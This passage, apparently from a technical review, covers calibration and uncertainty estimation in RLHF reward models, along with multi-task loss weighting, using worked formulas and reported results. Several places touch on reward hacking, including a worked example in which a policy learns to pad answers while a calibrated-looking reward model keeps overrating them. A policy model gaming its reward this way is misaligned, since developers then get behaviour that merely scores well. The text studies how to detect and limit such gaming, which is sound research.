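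Yan and colleagues use the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation as an answer's main reward. Their policy training also uses the lowest reward among the heads. As the derivation shows, the loss pushes every standard deviation towards zero. Each head also trains on an equal random share of the data, so no head should learn much more than the others about a given kind of answer. The smallest standard deviation may therefore reflect little more than initialisation and chance.

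On Yan and colleagues' preference test sets, BRME was right 75.6% of the time, compared with 74.5% for an ordinary reward model. The difference was 1.8 points on mathematics and 0.4 on comprehension. Yan and colleagues also count BRME's wider range of rewards and larger gaps between chosen and rejected answers as advantages, though a larger gap is useful only when the model ranks the two answers correctly. The accuracy gain is better evidence of an improvement, but the extra training stage could explain it even if the standard deviations contributed nothing. They acknowledge that reward hacking can continue when all the heads make similar errors.

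### Bayesian output layers

A Bayesian head keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. One common method is the Laplace approximation. The developer trains an ordinary head, then approximates the distribution by a normal one centred on the trained weights. The curvature of the loss determines its width, because data that strongly favour particular weights make the loss rise steeply around them. For a linear Bradley-Terry head, the curvature matrix is

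$$H=\lambda I+\sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\,d_nd_n^\top,$$

where $d_n$ is the difference between the two feature vectors in comparison $n$, $p_n$ is the predicted preference probability, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay. For a new pair with feature difference $d$, the variance of the score difference is $d^\top H^{-1}d$.

With $\lambda=1$, a unit difference along a direction in feature space has a variance of 1 if no comparison involves that direction. After 396 comparisons with unit differences along it and $p_n=0.5$, the curvature is $1+396/4=100$, so the variance is 0.01 and the standard deviation 0.1. The uncertainty falls with more data, and no variance head is needed. With 4,096 features, $H$ has about 16.8 million entries, or 67 megabytes at four bytes each. The same calculation over all of a language model's weights is usually infeasible, and *RewardUQ* notes that researchers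 typically apply it to the linear head or a LoRA adapter.

Dropout is a cheaper approximation. It switches off a random share $q$ of the features on each pass, and the spread of repeated scores serves as the uncertainty. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* applied it to the last layer of its reward networks. For a linear head whose remaining features are scaled up to compensate, the variance is

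$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i w_i^2h_i^2.$$

This formula does not include the number of training comparisons. If twice as much data led to the same weights, the estimated uncertainty would not change, whereas the Laplace variance would fall.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, treat both the weights and the features that feed them as random. For each answer, their head predicts distributions for a set of factors $\theta_j$, none of which can be negative. A shared set of weights $\Phi_j$, also random and non-negative, turns the factors into a reward:

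$$r=\sum_j\theta_j\Phi_j.$$

In their account, randomness in the factors represents aleatoric uncertainty, and randomness in the weights represents epistemic uncertainty. The training objective combines the Bradley-Terry loss with a penalty that keeps both sets of distributions close to priors that favour values near zero, so that few factors affect the reward.

The model makes better predictions than its baselines. With a 2-billion-parameter backbone and 40,000 training comparisons, it scored 72.5 on RewardBench, compared with 64.5 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 65.2 for an ensemble of them. On difficult pairs in which the worse answer is deliberately longer, the correlation between reward and length dropped from 0.488 to 0.123. This drop matters because much of the error that ensemble members share may come from features such as length, and measuring their disagreement cannot address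 shared error. However, these results don't show whether the model's uncertainty is higher where it is more likely to be wrong.

For the Finnish letter, the uncertainty could even be too low. With the factors held at their means, the variance that comes from the weights is

$$\sum_j \mathbb E[\theta_j]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi_j).$$

The variances of the weights are the same for every input. If unfamiliar text activates none of the learned factors, all the $\theta_j$ are close to zero, so the model would predict a reward near zero with almost no variance. Since no reward can be lower than zero, a policy would gain nothing from producing such text, but the low score would indicate poor quality when the model only lacks information about the text. The strength of the penalty also affects the fitted spreads. Strictly Bayesian training would give the penalty a weight of 1 in the objective as Duan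 and colleagues write it, but they found that $10^{-5}$ worked well, so the spreads need not match what Bayes' rule would give.

In both Duan and colleagues' method and a last-layer Laplace approximation, the backbone computes one fixed feature vector for each text, so neither method measures uncertainty about whether those features are the right ones.

Yan and colleagues proposed combining reward models with different backbones and different training data, and compared five such models with 8 to 177 billion parameters. The models' accuracy on a preference dataset ranged from 78.9% to 95.0%, and their average scores ranged from about $-1$ to 6.7, so the scores need rescaling before their spread can be used to estimate uncertainty. They did not train a policy on the combination because of the cost, which sharing a backbone is meant to avoid.

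## Checking whether the uncertainty outputs are calibrated

An uncertainty output is useful only if it corresponds to something a developer can observe. What that is depends on the output.

| Output | It is calibrated if | Labels for the check |
|---|---|---|
| Preference probability | Annotators choose A in 80% of the pairs for which the model gives A a probability of 80% | One vote per pair |
| Predicted vote share | The votes on each pair split as predicted | Several votes per pair |
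| Variance of the ratings | Ratings of answers with a predicted variance of 2 have a variance of 2 on average | Several ratings per answer |
| Upper confidence bound | A wins no more often than the bound allows | One vote per pair |

Testing a predicted vote share requires more than one vote per pair. Suppose a head predicts a 60/40 split for each of ten pairs, but everyone prefers A in six of them and everyone prefers B in the other four. With one vote per pair, A would get six votes and B four, so the head would look calibrated even though it is wrong about every pair.

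No label records a model's epistemic uncertainty, so developers can only check it indirectly, by testing whether the confidence bounds hold and whether the model makes more mistakes where its uncertainty output is higher.

### Measuring the gap

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and compares the average prediction $\bar p_m$ in bin $m$ with the observed frequency $f_m$. With $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions in bin $m$,

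$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert f_m-\bar p_m\rvert .$$

The Brier score and the log loss need no bins. For predictions $p_i$ and outcomes $y_i$ of 0 or 1,

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \text{log loss}=-\frac1n\sum_i\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big].$$

Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.8 on 100 pairs, and annotators agree with it on 65. The gap is 0.15, and the Brier score is

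$$0.65\times(0.8-1)^2+0.35\times(0.8-0)^2=0.026+0.224=0.250.$$

If the model had said 0.65 instead, the Brier score would be $0.65\times0.35^2+0.35\times0.65^2=0.2275$.

| Stated probability | Gap | Brier score | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.250 | 0.708 | 65% |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.647 | 65% |

A model that always predicts 50% gets a Brier score of 0.250 and a log loss of 0.693. The overconfident model does no better on either measure, although it ranks the answers correctly 65% of the time.

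Dividing every score difference by 2.24 changes a predicted preference probability of 0.8 to 0.65. The ranking of the answers stays the same, so accuracy does too. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so neither metric can be used to detect the change.

When all predictions equal $p$ and the observed frequency is $f$, the Brier score is $(p-f)^2+f(1-f)$. In the example, these terms are 0.0225 and 0.2275. Only the first term measures miscalibration. A lower Brier score, like those of Fang and colleagues' anchored models, can therefore also come from better ranking.

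The ECE measures only miscalibration, so an uninformative model that always outputs the average frequency has a perfect ECE of zero. Small bins can inflate the ECE of a well-calibrated model. With ten pairs in a bin, a perfectly calibrated prediction of 0.8 differs from the observed frequency by about 0.10 on average. Preference datasets also tend to list the chosen answer first, which makes the first answer win 100% of the time in every bin. *RewardUQ* avoids this by counting each pair twice, once in each order.

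### Temperature and Platt scaling

The correction that takes the least compute is applied after training. The developer fits a temperature $T$ on held-out pairs with one vote each, so that the preference probability becomes $\sigma((r_A-r_B)/T)$. In the worked example, $T=2.24$.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, in $\sigma(ad+b)$, where $d$ is the score or score difference. For a choice between A and B, $b$ should be zero, because otherwise the probabilities for the two orders don't add up to 1. For single answers, $b$ sets the zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) applied the logistic function to a Skywork reward model's raw scores, without fitting $a$ or $b$, to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The estimates averaged 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct. Platt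 scaling with 100 labels reduced the ECE from 0.455 to 0.073. The Brier score was still 0.217, not far below the 0.249 that a constant prediction of 47% would get.

*WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on people's real conversations with chatbots, reports an ECE of 2.76% after Platt scaling of score margins. It fitted the two scaling parameters on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half, so the result is weak evidence of calibration on other kinds of text. A single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident about legal letters and underconfident about poems.

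Fitting a temperature also doesn't check the output of a variance head. If the squared deviations of ratings from the predicted means average four times the predicted variances, doubling every predicted standard deviation corrects the overall scale. But part of that excess may come from errors in the predicted means, so a head meant to predict disagreement needs to be compared with the spread of different annotators' ratings of the same answer.

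### Training a calibration output with the other heads

A designer could add a calibration head that predicts the probability that the preference head is right, and train both at once. The ordinary training pairs are poor data for the calibration head because a large backbone can memorise them. If the preference head is right on 99% of the training pairs but only 70% of new ones, the calibration head learns to output 99%. It needs to be trained on comparisons that the preference loss does not use.

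The losses may also pull the backbone in different directions. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) derives a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration when training optimises both together. It analyses policies that learn from checkable problems, so it applies to reward models only by analogy.

Probabilistic reward models instead build the probabilities into the main output. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports the following RewardBench results for 32-billion-parameter models, with ECE calculated over three quality levels (bad, normal and good).

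| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.6% | 26.7% |
| Ordinal probabilistic model | 81.0% | 10.6% |
| The same with additional tuning | 90.9% | 5.2% |

If accuracy and ECE were measured on the same predictions, and each model is overconfident at every confidence level, then adding a model's accuracy to its ECE gives its average confidence. The results are 96%, 92% and 96%. The best model would then be as confident as the baseline, and its calibration would have improved because it is right more often.

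### A calibrator on a frozen backbone

A calibrator can also be trained on the backbone's features after all other training has finished. It can then correct the uncertainty outputs differently for different kinds of text, and training it can't make the preference score worse.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, did this for process reward models, which score a partial solution to a problem after each step. They interpreted the score as the probability that a given language model would go on to reach the correct answer. To obtain labels, they had the language model finish each partial solution several times and counted the successes. They then replaced the reward model's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, and trained only that layer. For a success rate $\tilde p$ and a predicted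 quantile $q$ at level $\beta$, the loss is

$$\beta\max(0,\tilde p-q)+(1-\beta)\max(0,q-\tilde p).$$

At $\beta=0.1$, the loss for predicting too high is nine times the loss for predicting too low by the same amount. The best prediction is therefore low enough that the true rate falls below it only 10% of the time.

The calibration questions came from MATH, a set of competition problems. On harder problems from AIME, another mathematics competition, the ECE for one 7-billion-parameter language model fell from 0.508 to 0.069. Temperature scaling and two other standard corrections typically failed on AIME. On MATH, the same model's ECE fell only from 0.110 to 0.086, and a variant of ECE that weights all bins equally got slightly worse. Some of the gains on AIME are easy to achieve, because the weakest language model solved only 0.4% of the problems. An output near zero for every partial solution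 would have been almost perfectly calibrated for that model.

Still, the calibrated values were useful for deciding how many answers to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, a 99% chance of at least one success takes about $\ln 0.01/\ln(1-p)$ attempts, which is 44 for $p=0.1$ and 2 for $p=0.9$. With the original, overconfident scores, this rule sampled about one answer per MATH problem, and the weakest model solved 22.8%. With the calibrated 10% quantile, the rule used 64% of a 64-sample budget, and the same model solved 46.2%, close to the 47.6% it solved with the full budget.

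Separately predicted quantiles can cross, so that the 10% quantile lies above the 50% one. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) prevent this by taking the derivative of a network that is convex in its input. The derivative of a convex function never decreases, so a higher quantile level never gets a lower prediction. The developer can also request any level without retraining. They report better calibration than quantile regression when the process reward model already ranks solutions reliably.

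A frozen backbone limits how well any calibrator can work. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained new heads on two versions of a 27-billion-parameter language model, using the same 1,600 correctness labels. The Brier score was 0.198 with features from the original version and 0.177 with features from a version already trained to answer multiple-choice questions with probabilities.

### RewardUQ

The methods above correct one probability at a time. *RewardUQ* (February 2026) compares four architectures for reward models that also output an interval for each answer's reward.

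| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | Spread of 20 small nonlinear heads | Frozen |
| Adapter ensemble | Spread of 8 LoRA adapters, each with a linear head | Adapted separately for each member |
| Dropout | Spread over 20 random dropout masks | Trained |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation for one head | Frozen |

The dropout method trains a policy directly on comparisons, using direct preference optimization (DPO). It has no reward head and derives the reward from the log ratio of an answer's probabilities under the trained policy and the starting model.

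Each method outputs a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which give the interval $r\pm\beta u$. The multiplier $\beta$ is 2 for the head ensemble and dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian head, so the intervals don't share a probability level. To get the upper bound on the probability that A beats B, subtract the bottom of B's interval from the top of A's and apply the sigmoid $\sigma$. The lower bound uses the bottom of A's interval and the top of B's. If the rewards are 1 and 0, $u=0.3$ and $\beta=2$, the intervals are 0.4 to 1.6 and $-0.6$ to 0.6. The predicted probability that A wins is then $\sigma(1)=0.73$, with bounds of $\sigma(-0.2)=0.45$ and $\sigma(2.2)=0.90$.

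These intervals overlap, so *RewardUQ* counts the prediction as unconfident. A good model should have many confident correct predictions (CT, as a share of all pairs) and few confident false ones (CF). With $w$ for accuracy, the ranking score is

$$\mathrm{RS}_\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{CT}}{w+\alpha(1-w)}-\frac{\mathrm{CF}}{(1-w)+\alpha w},\qquad \alpha=0.2.$$

Suppose a model is right on 80% of pairs, and 50% of its predictions are confident and correct while 5% are confident but wrong. It scores 0.46. If it reported zero uncertainty everywhere, all its predictions would count as confident, and it would still score 0.40. A model with 90% accuracy and zero uncertainty would score 0.62. A more accurate model can therefore get a higher ranking score even if its uncertainty output is useless.

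A separate measure, the expected bound calibration error, can detect such intervals. It sorts the upper bounds into bins and averages the amounts by which the observed frequencies exceed them. But a model can get a perfect score by always giving bounds of 0 and 1, so the two measures have to be used together.

The researchers trained on three preference datasets and tested on RewardBench. They started from general Qwen 3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and from Skywork reward models of up to 8 billion, already trained on about 26 million comparisons. The starting model and its size mattered most. Methods with a frozen backbone gained the most from starting with a reward model, but did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout when starting from a general model. The Bayesian head had the best ranking score in most settings, but scored lower than the head ensemble when both were trained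 on UltraFeedback. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

Calibration differed less. The ECE generally stayed below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04, though the bound error of the head ensemble rose sharply on the 32-billion-parameter general model. Calibration may have been similar partly because the researchers, when choosing training settings, first excluded those with an ECE above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01 on validation data. They did not train any policies on the outputs. RewardBench has one correct winner per pair, so good calibration there does not show that a model predicts how people's votes split.

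### Reward functions that reproduce the vote

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, address vote shares with a set of reward functions, each with a weight $\alpha_j$ and the weights summing to 1. The predicted share for A is the total weight of the functions that score A higher:

$$\hat p(A\succ B)=\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf 1[r_j(A)>r_j(B)].$$

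A set of weighted reward functions is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference between the total weight of the functions that prefer one response to another and the true share of annotators who do averages at most $\varepsilon$ across pairs. Two functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 can reproduce the vote on the eulogy with the joke. Like separate heads for each camp, they can represent the three eulogies that the Gaussian formula could not.

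In principle, a small set of functions is enough. If we draw $k$ functions at random from the annotators' own preferences, the predicted share has variance $p(1-p)/k$, at most $1/(4k)$. An average squared error of 0.01 therefore needs no more than 25 functions, however many annotators there are. But Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with every vote share known.

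The researchers' practical method adds one function at a time. It trains the first on soft labels and each later one on the remaining error, then refits all the weights. Each function is a new head on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers describe the model's other weights as frozen, so in principle all the heads could share one forward pass.

On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, sets of two to four reward functions had a lower error than is possible for a single function that can only output 0 or 1 for each pair. For a pair on which annotators split 60/40, the lowest possible error of such a function is $0.4^2=0.16$. But an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can output 0.6 for that pair and have no error, so the result does not show that the set predicts vote shares better than one score trained on soft labels. The set's advantage is that each function can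 be used to train a separate policy with a consistent point of view.

The functions in a mixture need not match real groups of people, because many different mixtures produce the same vote shares. A model can also predict the correct shares for pairs but the wrong shares for "best of five". *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) defines separate calibration errors for whole rankings, for smaller sets of items and for the top places.

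A vote-share head looks less accurate than it is when each pair has few annotators. If the true vote share is $p$, even a perfect prediction has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/n$ against the share observed from $n$ votes. This error is 0.0625 for an evenly split pair with four annotators, as in MultiPref. The same amount is added to every model's expected error, so comparisons between models remain fair.

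### When the policy changes the answers

Calibration is always defined over a particular set of answers. Halpern and colleagues use answers from the starting policy, and a held-out test uses answers from the models that supplied the dataset. Training then changes the policy's answers.

Suppose a reward model gives a score of 0.8 to both careful and padded answers, but careful answers are good 90% of the time and padded ones 40% of the time. If the held-out data contain four careful answers for each padded one, then $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.4=0.80$ of the answers are good, and the score is calibrated on those data. If the policy learns to pad and the proportions reverse, only $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.4=0.50$ are good. The reward model still gives them 0.8, and repeating the test on the original held-out data would not reveal the error.

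*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that fitting a reward model to the starting policy's answers gives an inconsistent estimate for the updated policy. Its method periodically retrains the reward model, giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy is more likely to produce. This can't help with answers missing from the old data. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the policy's current answers during PPO. Both papers report better policies, but this is only indirect evidence about calibration.

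Calibration alone does not prevent a reward model from systematically biasing the policy's updates, although *SWE-RM* (2025), on reward models for programming agents, argues that it does. A model that gives every answer the policy's average success rate is calibrated, but the policy's expected update is zero because every answer gets the same reward.

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration on answers from the policy being trained. Their judge outputs the probability that a solution is correct, after Platt scaling on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with GRPO for 100 steps and checked all 25,600 sampled answers against the answer key. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that takes the probability from the same base model's next-token predictions. The average reward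 stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true success rate throughout training and showed no sign of growing overconfidence.

In a separate run on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge became overconfident. Its average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The AUROC was still 0.89, so a check of the ranking alone would have missed the overconfidence. The choice of problems was enough to cause the miscalibration, without any reward hacking. The experiments used one random seed, and the researchers work for the company that built the judge. Answers to math problems are also definitely right or wrong, unlike most preferences.

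Fresh labels on the current policy's answers would show the size of the gap and whether rescaling can close it. Refitting one or two numbers may be enough if the ranking still holds, as it did on the hard problems, but no temperature can repair a failed ranking, and the reward model then needs new training data. About 250 labels on answers scored near 0.8 give a standard error of 0.025, enough to detect a gap of 0.05 with reasonable confidence. A smaller sample can still help. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's offline tests on programming problems, refitting with 100 labels lowered the ECE from 0.142 to 0.090. Checking predicted disagreement takes more labels because several people have to judge each fresh pair. Developers have to repeat the check as the policy changes.

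## Weighting the losses of several heads

The loss weights matter mainly when the backbone trains along with the heads, because they then determine how strongly each head changes the shared features. With $\lambda_j$ as the loss weight of head $j$ and $\theta$ as the backbone's weights, the joint objective and its gradient are

$$L=\sum_j\lambda_jL_j,\qquad \nabla_\theta L=\sum_j\lambda_j\nabla_\theta L_j .$$

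A head's influence on the backbone depends on its loss weight multiplied by the size of its gradient, and gradient sizes can differ greatly between losses.

### Why equal weights are not neutral

If the preference head of a reward model that also predicts five attribute ratings scores both answers equally at the start of training, the Bradley-Terry loss is $\ln 2\approx0.693$, and its derivative with respect to the score difference is $\sigma(0)-1=-0.5$. If each predicted rating is off by 2 points, the squared errors add up to $5\times2^2=20$, and the derivative with respect to each rating has size $2\times2=4$.

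How strongly these errors pull on the feature vector also depends on the heads' weights. If the heads' weight vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the preference head pulls on each answer's features with strength 0.5. The five ratings together pull with strength $4\sqrt5\approx8.9$, about 18 times as much. This imbalance can persist during training. Once the chosen answer leads by 2 points and each rating is off by 0.5, the strengths are 0.12 and 2.2, a ratio of about 19.

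Rescaling the ratings and averaging their losses can reverse the imbalance. Dividing all the ratings by 4 divides their loss, and its pull on the backbone, by 16. Averaging the loss over the five ratings instead of summing it divides both by another 5. The ratings' initial pull drops from 8.9 to 0.11, which is less than a quarter of the preference head's, although every $\lambda_j$ is still 1.

The ratios between the weights matter more than their overall size. With plain gradient descent, multiplying every $\lambda_j$ by ten is the same as multiplying the learning rate by ten. With Adam, the optimiser most developers use for language models, the change has almost no effect because Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient.

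### Weights hidden in the batches

The mix of datasets acts as a second set of weights. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, used this deliberately. They trained models to translate English into two languages and set each language's weight through its share of the training batch. If head $j$ has a share $p_j$ of the items and the developer averages the loss over the batch, the expected loss is

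$$\sum_j p_j\lambda_jL_j .$$

A batch with 80% preference pairs and 20% rated answers gives the preference loss four times the weight of the rating loss, even if both loss weights are 1. If the developer samples in proportion to the amount of data, doubling the number of preference pairs raises the ratio to eight to one.

Missing labels can also change a head's effective weight. Suppose only 10% of the items have judgements from several annotators. The disagreement head has no loss on the other 90%, and many training programs enter a zero for them. Averaging over the whole batch then reduces the disagreement loss to a tenth of its average over the labelled items, so a nominal weight of 1 has the effect of 0.1.

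The remedy is to average each loss over the items that have the label it needs, as Fang and colleagues do for their votes and anchor labels. In small batches, this weights labelled items unequally. If 10% of items have the label, a batch of 16 contains 1.6 of them on average, and 19% of batches contain none ($0.9^{16}$). The only labelled item in a batch gets three times the weight of an item in a batch with three. Dividing the summed loss by the expected number, 1.6, gives every labelled item the same weight.

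### Searching for fixed weights

The simplest method is to train the model with several sets of weights and keep the best, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of tasks. Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, count 36 combinations for three tasks if the weights are positive, sum to 1 and change in steps of 0.1. They tried each combination with three learning rates on an image dataset, and only three of the 108 runs beat separate networks for each task. Steps of 0.1 can also be too coarse, since the best weights they found on street scenes were 0.02 for labelling the objects and 0.98 for estimating depth.

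A reward model with ten heads has nine loss weights to set relative to the first head's, so trying every combination of four values per weight would take $4^9=262{,}144$ runs. A developer can avoid most of these runs by standardising the attribute ratings to the same variance and giving their losses one common weight.

A weighted sum also has a theoretical limit. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model has a lower loss on one head without having a higher loss on another. Minimising a weighted sum with positive weights always yields a Pareto-optimal model, as Xin and colleagues note, but some Pareto-optimal models may be out of reach. Suppose only three models are possible:

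| Model | Preference loss | Disagreement loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| C | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Model B is Pareto optimal, but no positive weights select it. If the weights sum to 1, its weighted loss is always 2.2, while the lower of the weighted losses of A and C never exceeds 2.0. This can happen with neural networks, but not when all the losses are convex in the trained parameters, as with linear heads on a frozen backbone. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that a weighted sum cannot in general reach every trade-off.

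Training in stages makes some of the weights unnecessary. ArmoRM needed no weight between its preference loss and its rating loss, because the two never changed the same parameters at the same time. In effect, the rating loss had a weight of zero while the backbone trained, so the ratings could not improve the features.

### Learning the weights from the noise

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, let training set the weights. Their network takes a photograph of a street, labels the objects in it and estimates how far away they are. They assume that each task's labels equal the right prediction plus Gaussian noise, whose variance $\sigma_j^2$ is the same for every input. For two outputs with squared errors $L_1$ and $L_2$, maximum likelihood gives the objective

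$$\frac{L_1}{2\sigma_1^2}+\frac{L_2}{2\sigma_2^2}+\ln\sigma_1+\ln\sigma_2 .$$

The network learns $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ along with its other parameters. Without the logarithms, training could reduce the objective by making both variances infinite, which would set the loss weights to zero.

To find the best variance for one head, set the derivative with respect to $\sigma_j$ to zero:

$$-\frac{L_j}{\sigma_j^3}+\frac1{\sigma_j}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\sigma_j^2=L_j .$$

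Each learned variance settles at that head's own average loss, so the loss weight becomes $1/(2L_j)$ and each head contributes $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\ln L_j$ to the total. Halving a loss from 20 to 10 now lowers the total by the same amount as halving one from 0.2 to 0.1, so the units of the ratings no longer matter. In the opening example, a separate variance for each rating would settle at 4 and give a weight of 1/8, which reduces the derivative from 4 to 0.5.

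For classification, Kendall and colleagues use an approximation, $L_j/\sigma_j^2+\ln\sigma_j$. The variance $\sigma_j^2$ that minimizes it is $2L_j$, so the weight is again $1/(2L_j)$. The Bradley-Terry loss is a two-class classification loss, and its initial value of 0.693 gives a weight of 0.72.

The method gives less weight to heads whose labels are irreducibly noisy. Suppose people's helpfulness ratings vary around their mean with a variance of 1, and their verbosity ratings with a variance of 0.05, because length is easy to judge. Even if the heads predict both means perfectly, their losses are 1 and 0.05, so the weights are 0.5 for helpfulness and 10 for verbosity. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), a survey of computer vision, calls this an advantage when annotations are noisy. That is reasonable if the noise comes from careless annotators. In a reward model,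 however, it may come from people who want different things, and few developers would want to train the backbone with 20 times as much weight on the verbosity loss as on the helpfulness loss.

Disagreement between annotators also limits the preference head's weight. In the data of Ouyang and colleagues, two annotators agreed 73% of the time, as they would if every pair split 84 to 16. The average Bradley-Terry loss on such votes cannot fall below 0.44 on new data, so the head's weight should not exceed about 1.1. A rating head that memorises its training answers has no such limit. At a training loss of 0.001 its weight is 500, which encourages further memorisation. This may be one reason why Kirchdorfer and colleagues found the method prone to overfitting.

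They also found that the learned weights can adapt slowly. In one experiment with a poor but commonly used starting value, the weights needed about 100 epochs, a quarter of the training, to catch up with those of a run that started well. A reward model that trains for one or two epochs might never catch up. Their alternative calculates the weights directly from the current losses:

$$\lambda_j=\frac{e^{1/(L_jT)}}{\sum_i e^{1/(L_iT)}} .$$

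The temperature $T$ controls how evenly the weights are spread, so the developer tunes only one number, however many heads there are. But the formula still favours heads with small losses, and the exponential makes the choice of units matter again.

### How a variance head reweights its own mean

Kendall and colleagues learn one variance for each task. A variance head predicts one for each answer, so it also sets a weight for each answer. For a rating $y$, the derivative of the Gaussian loss with respect to the predicted mean is

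$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\mu}=\frac{\mu-y}{s^2}.$$

If the predicted mean is wrong by 2, the derivative of the loss with respect to the mean has size 2 at a variance of 1 and only 0.5 at a variance of 4. Raising the variance on a badly predicted answer therefore removes most of the gradient that would correct the mean.

This is the right response to noisy labels, since a single noisy rating is weak evidence of the average. But early in training, the predicted mean may be wrong because the backbone has not yet learned a pattern that all the annotators follow. The predicted variance then rises, which slows the mean's improvement, and the remaining error keeps the variance high. If the variance always matches the squared error, so that $s=|y-\mu|$, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\mu$ has size $1/|y-\mu|$, so the worst predictions get the smallest corrections.

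Seitzer and colleagues (2022) proposed a remedy called β-NLL (NLL stands for negative log-likelihood). It multiplies each answer's loss by a power of the predicted variance:

$$L_\beta=\operatorname{sg}\big[s^{2\beta}\big]\left(\ln s+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

Here sg, for "stop gradient", means the optimiser treats the factor as a constant. The variance that minimises the loss for a given error therefore does not change, but the derivative with respect to the mean becomes $(\mu-y)/s^{2-2\beta}$. At $\beta=0$ this is the ordinary Gaussian loss, and at $\beta=1$ the mean learns as it would with a fixed variance of 1. The table gives the size of the derivative when the variance matches the squared error.

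| Error in the mean | $\beta=0$ | $\beta=0.5$ | $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

With $\beta=0.5$, all errors get an equal correction. With $\beta=1$, large errors get large corrections again, but so do answers whose ratings are merely noisy. How strongly the rating loss affects training also depends once more on the units, so a developer who changes $\beta$ has to retune the loss weight.

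Gaussian models trained on votes behave similarly. When two means are equal, the derivative of the vote loss with respect to their difference has size $0.80/\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}$, so doubling both standard deviations halves the derivative. This could partly explain why the Gaussian model trained only on winners was so inaccurate in *Diverging Preferences*, though the comparison in that paper did not test this explanation.

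### Balancing gradients with GradNorm

The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) divides the methods that adjust weights during training into loss balancing and gradient balancing. Kendall's method balances losses. GradNorm, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, balances gradients. It measures the length of each head's weighted gradient at a shared layer, usually the last one:

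$$G_j=\lambda_j\lVert\nabla_WL_j\rVert ,$$

where $W$ stands for that layer's weights. It also measures how much of its initial loss each head still has, compared with the average head:

$$\rho_j=\frac{L_j(t)/L_j(0)}{\text{mean over heads of }L_i(t)/L_i(0)} .$$

GradNorm then adjusts the loss weights to bring each $G_j$ closer to $\bar G\rho_j^{\alpha}$, where $\bar G$ is the average gradient length. At $\alpha=0$ all heads get gradients of equal length. A larger $\alpha$ gives larger gradients to heads that are learning slowly.

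Suppose the preference loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.55, which is 80% of its starting value, and the rating loss has fallen from 20 to 8, which is 40%. Dividing each percentage by their average, 60%, gives $\rho$ = 1.33 for preferences and 0.67 for ratings. With $\alpha=1$ and an average gradient length of 3, GradNorm's target lengths are 4 for preferences and 2 for ratings.

GradNorm tends to give more weight to heads with noisy labels, whereas Kendall's method gives them less. Suppose the helpfulness and verbosity losses both start at 1.25 and fall to the limits set by their noise, 1 and 0.05. Helpfulness still has 80% of its initial loss and verbosity has 4%. With $\alpha=1$, GradNorm's target for the helpfulness gradient is 20 times as long as its target for the verbosity gradient, although there is nothing left to learn about either and the gradients are mostly noise. Neither method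 distinguishes a head that has reached its noise limit from one that needs more training, or accounts for how much the developer cares about each output.

### Adaptive weights against fixed ones

In their original tests, Kendall and colleagues reported better results with learned weights than with any fixed weights they tried. On small images from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the depth error was 0.533 pixels with learned weights, 0.573 with the best fixed weights and 0.640 for a network trained on depth alone. But all these models used the same learning rate.

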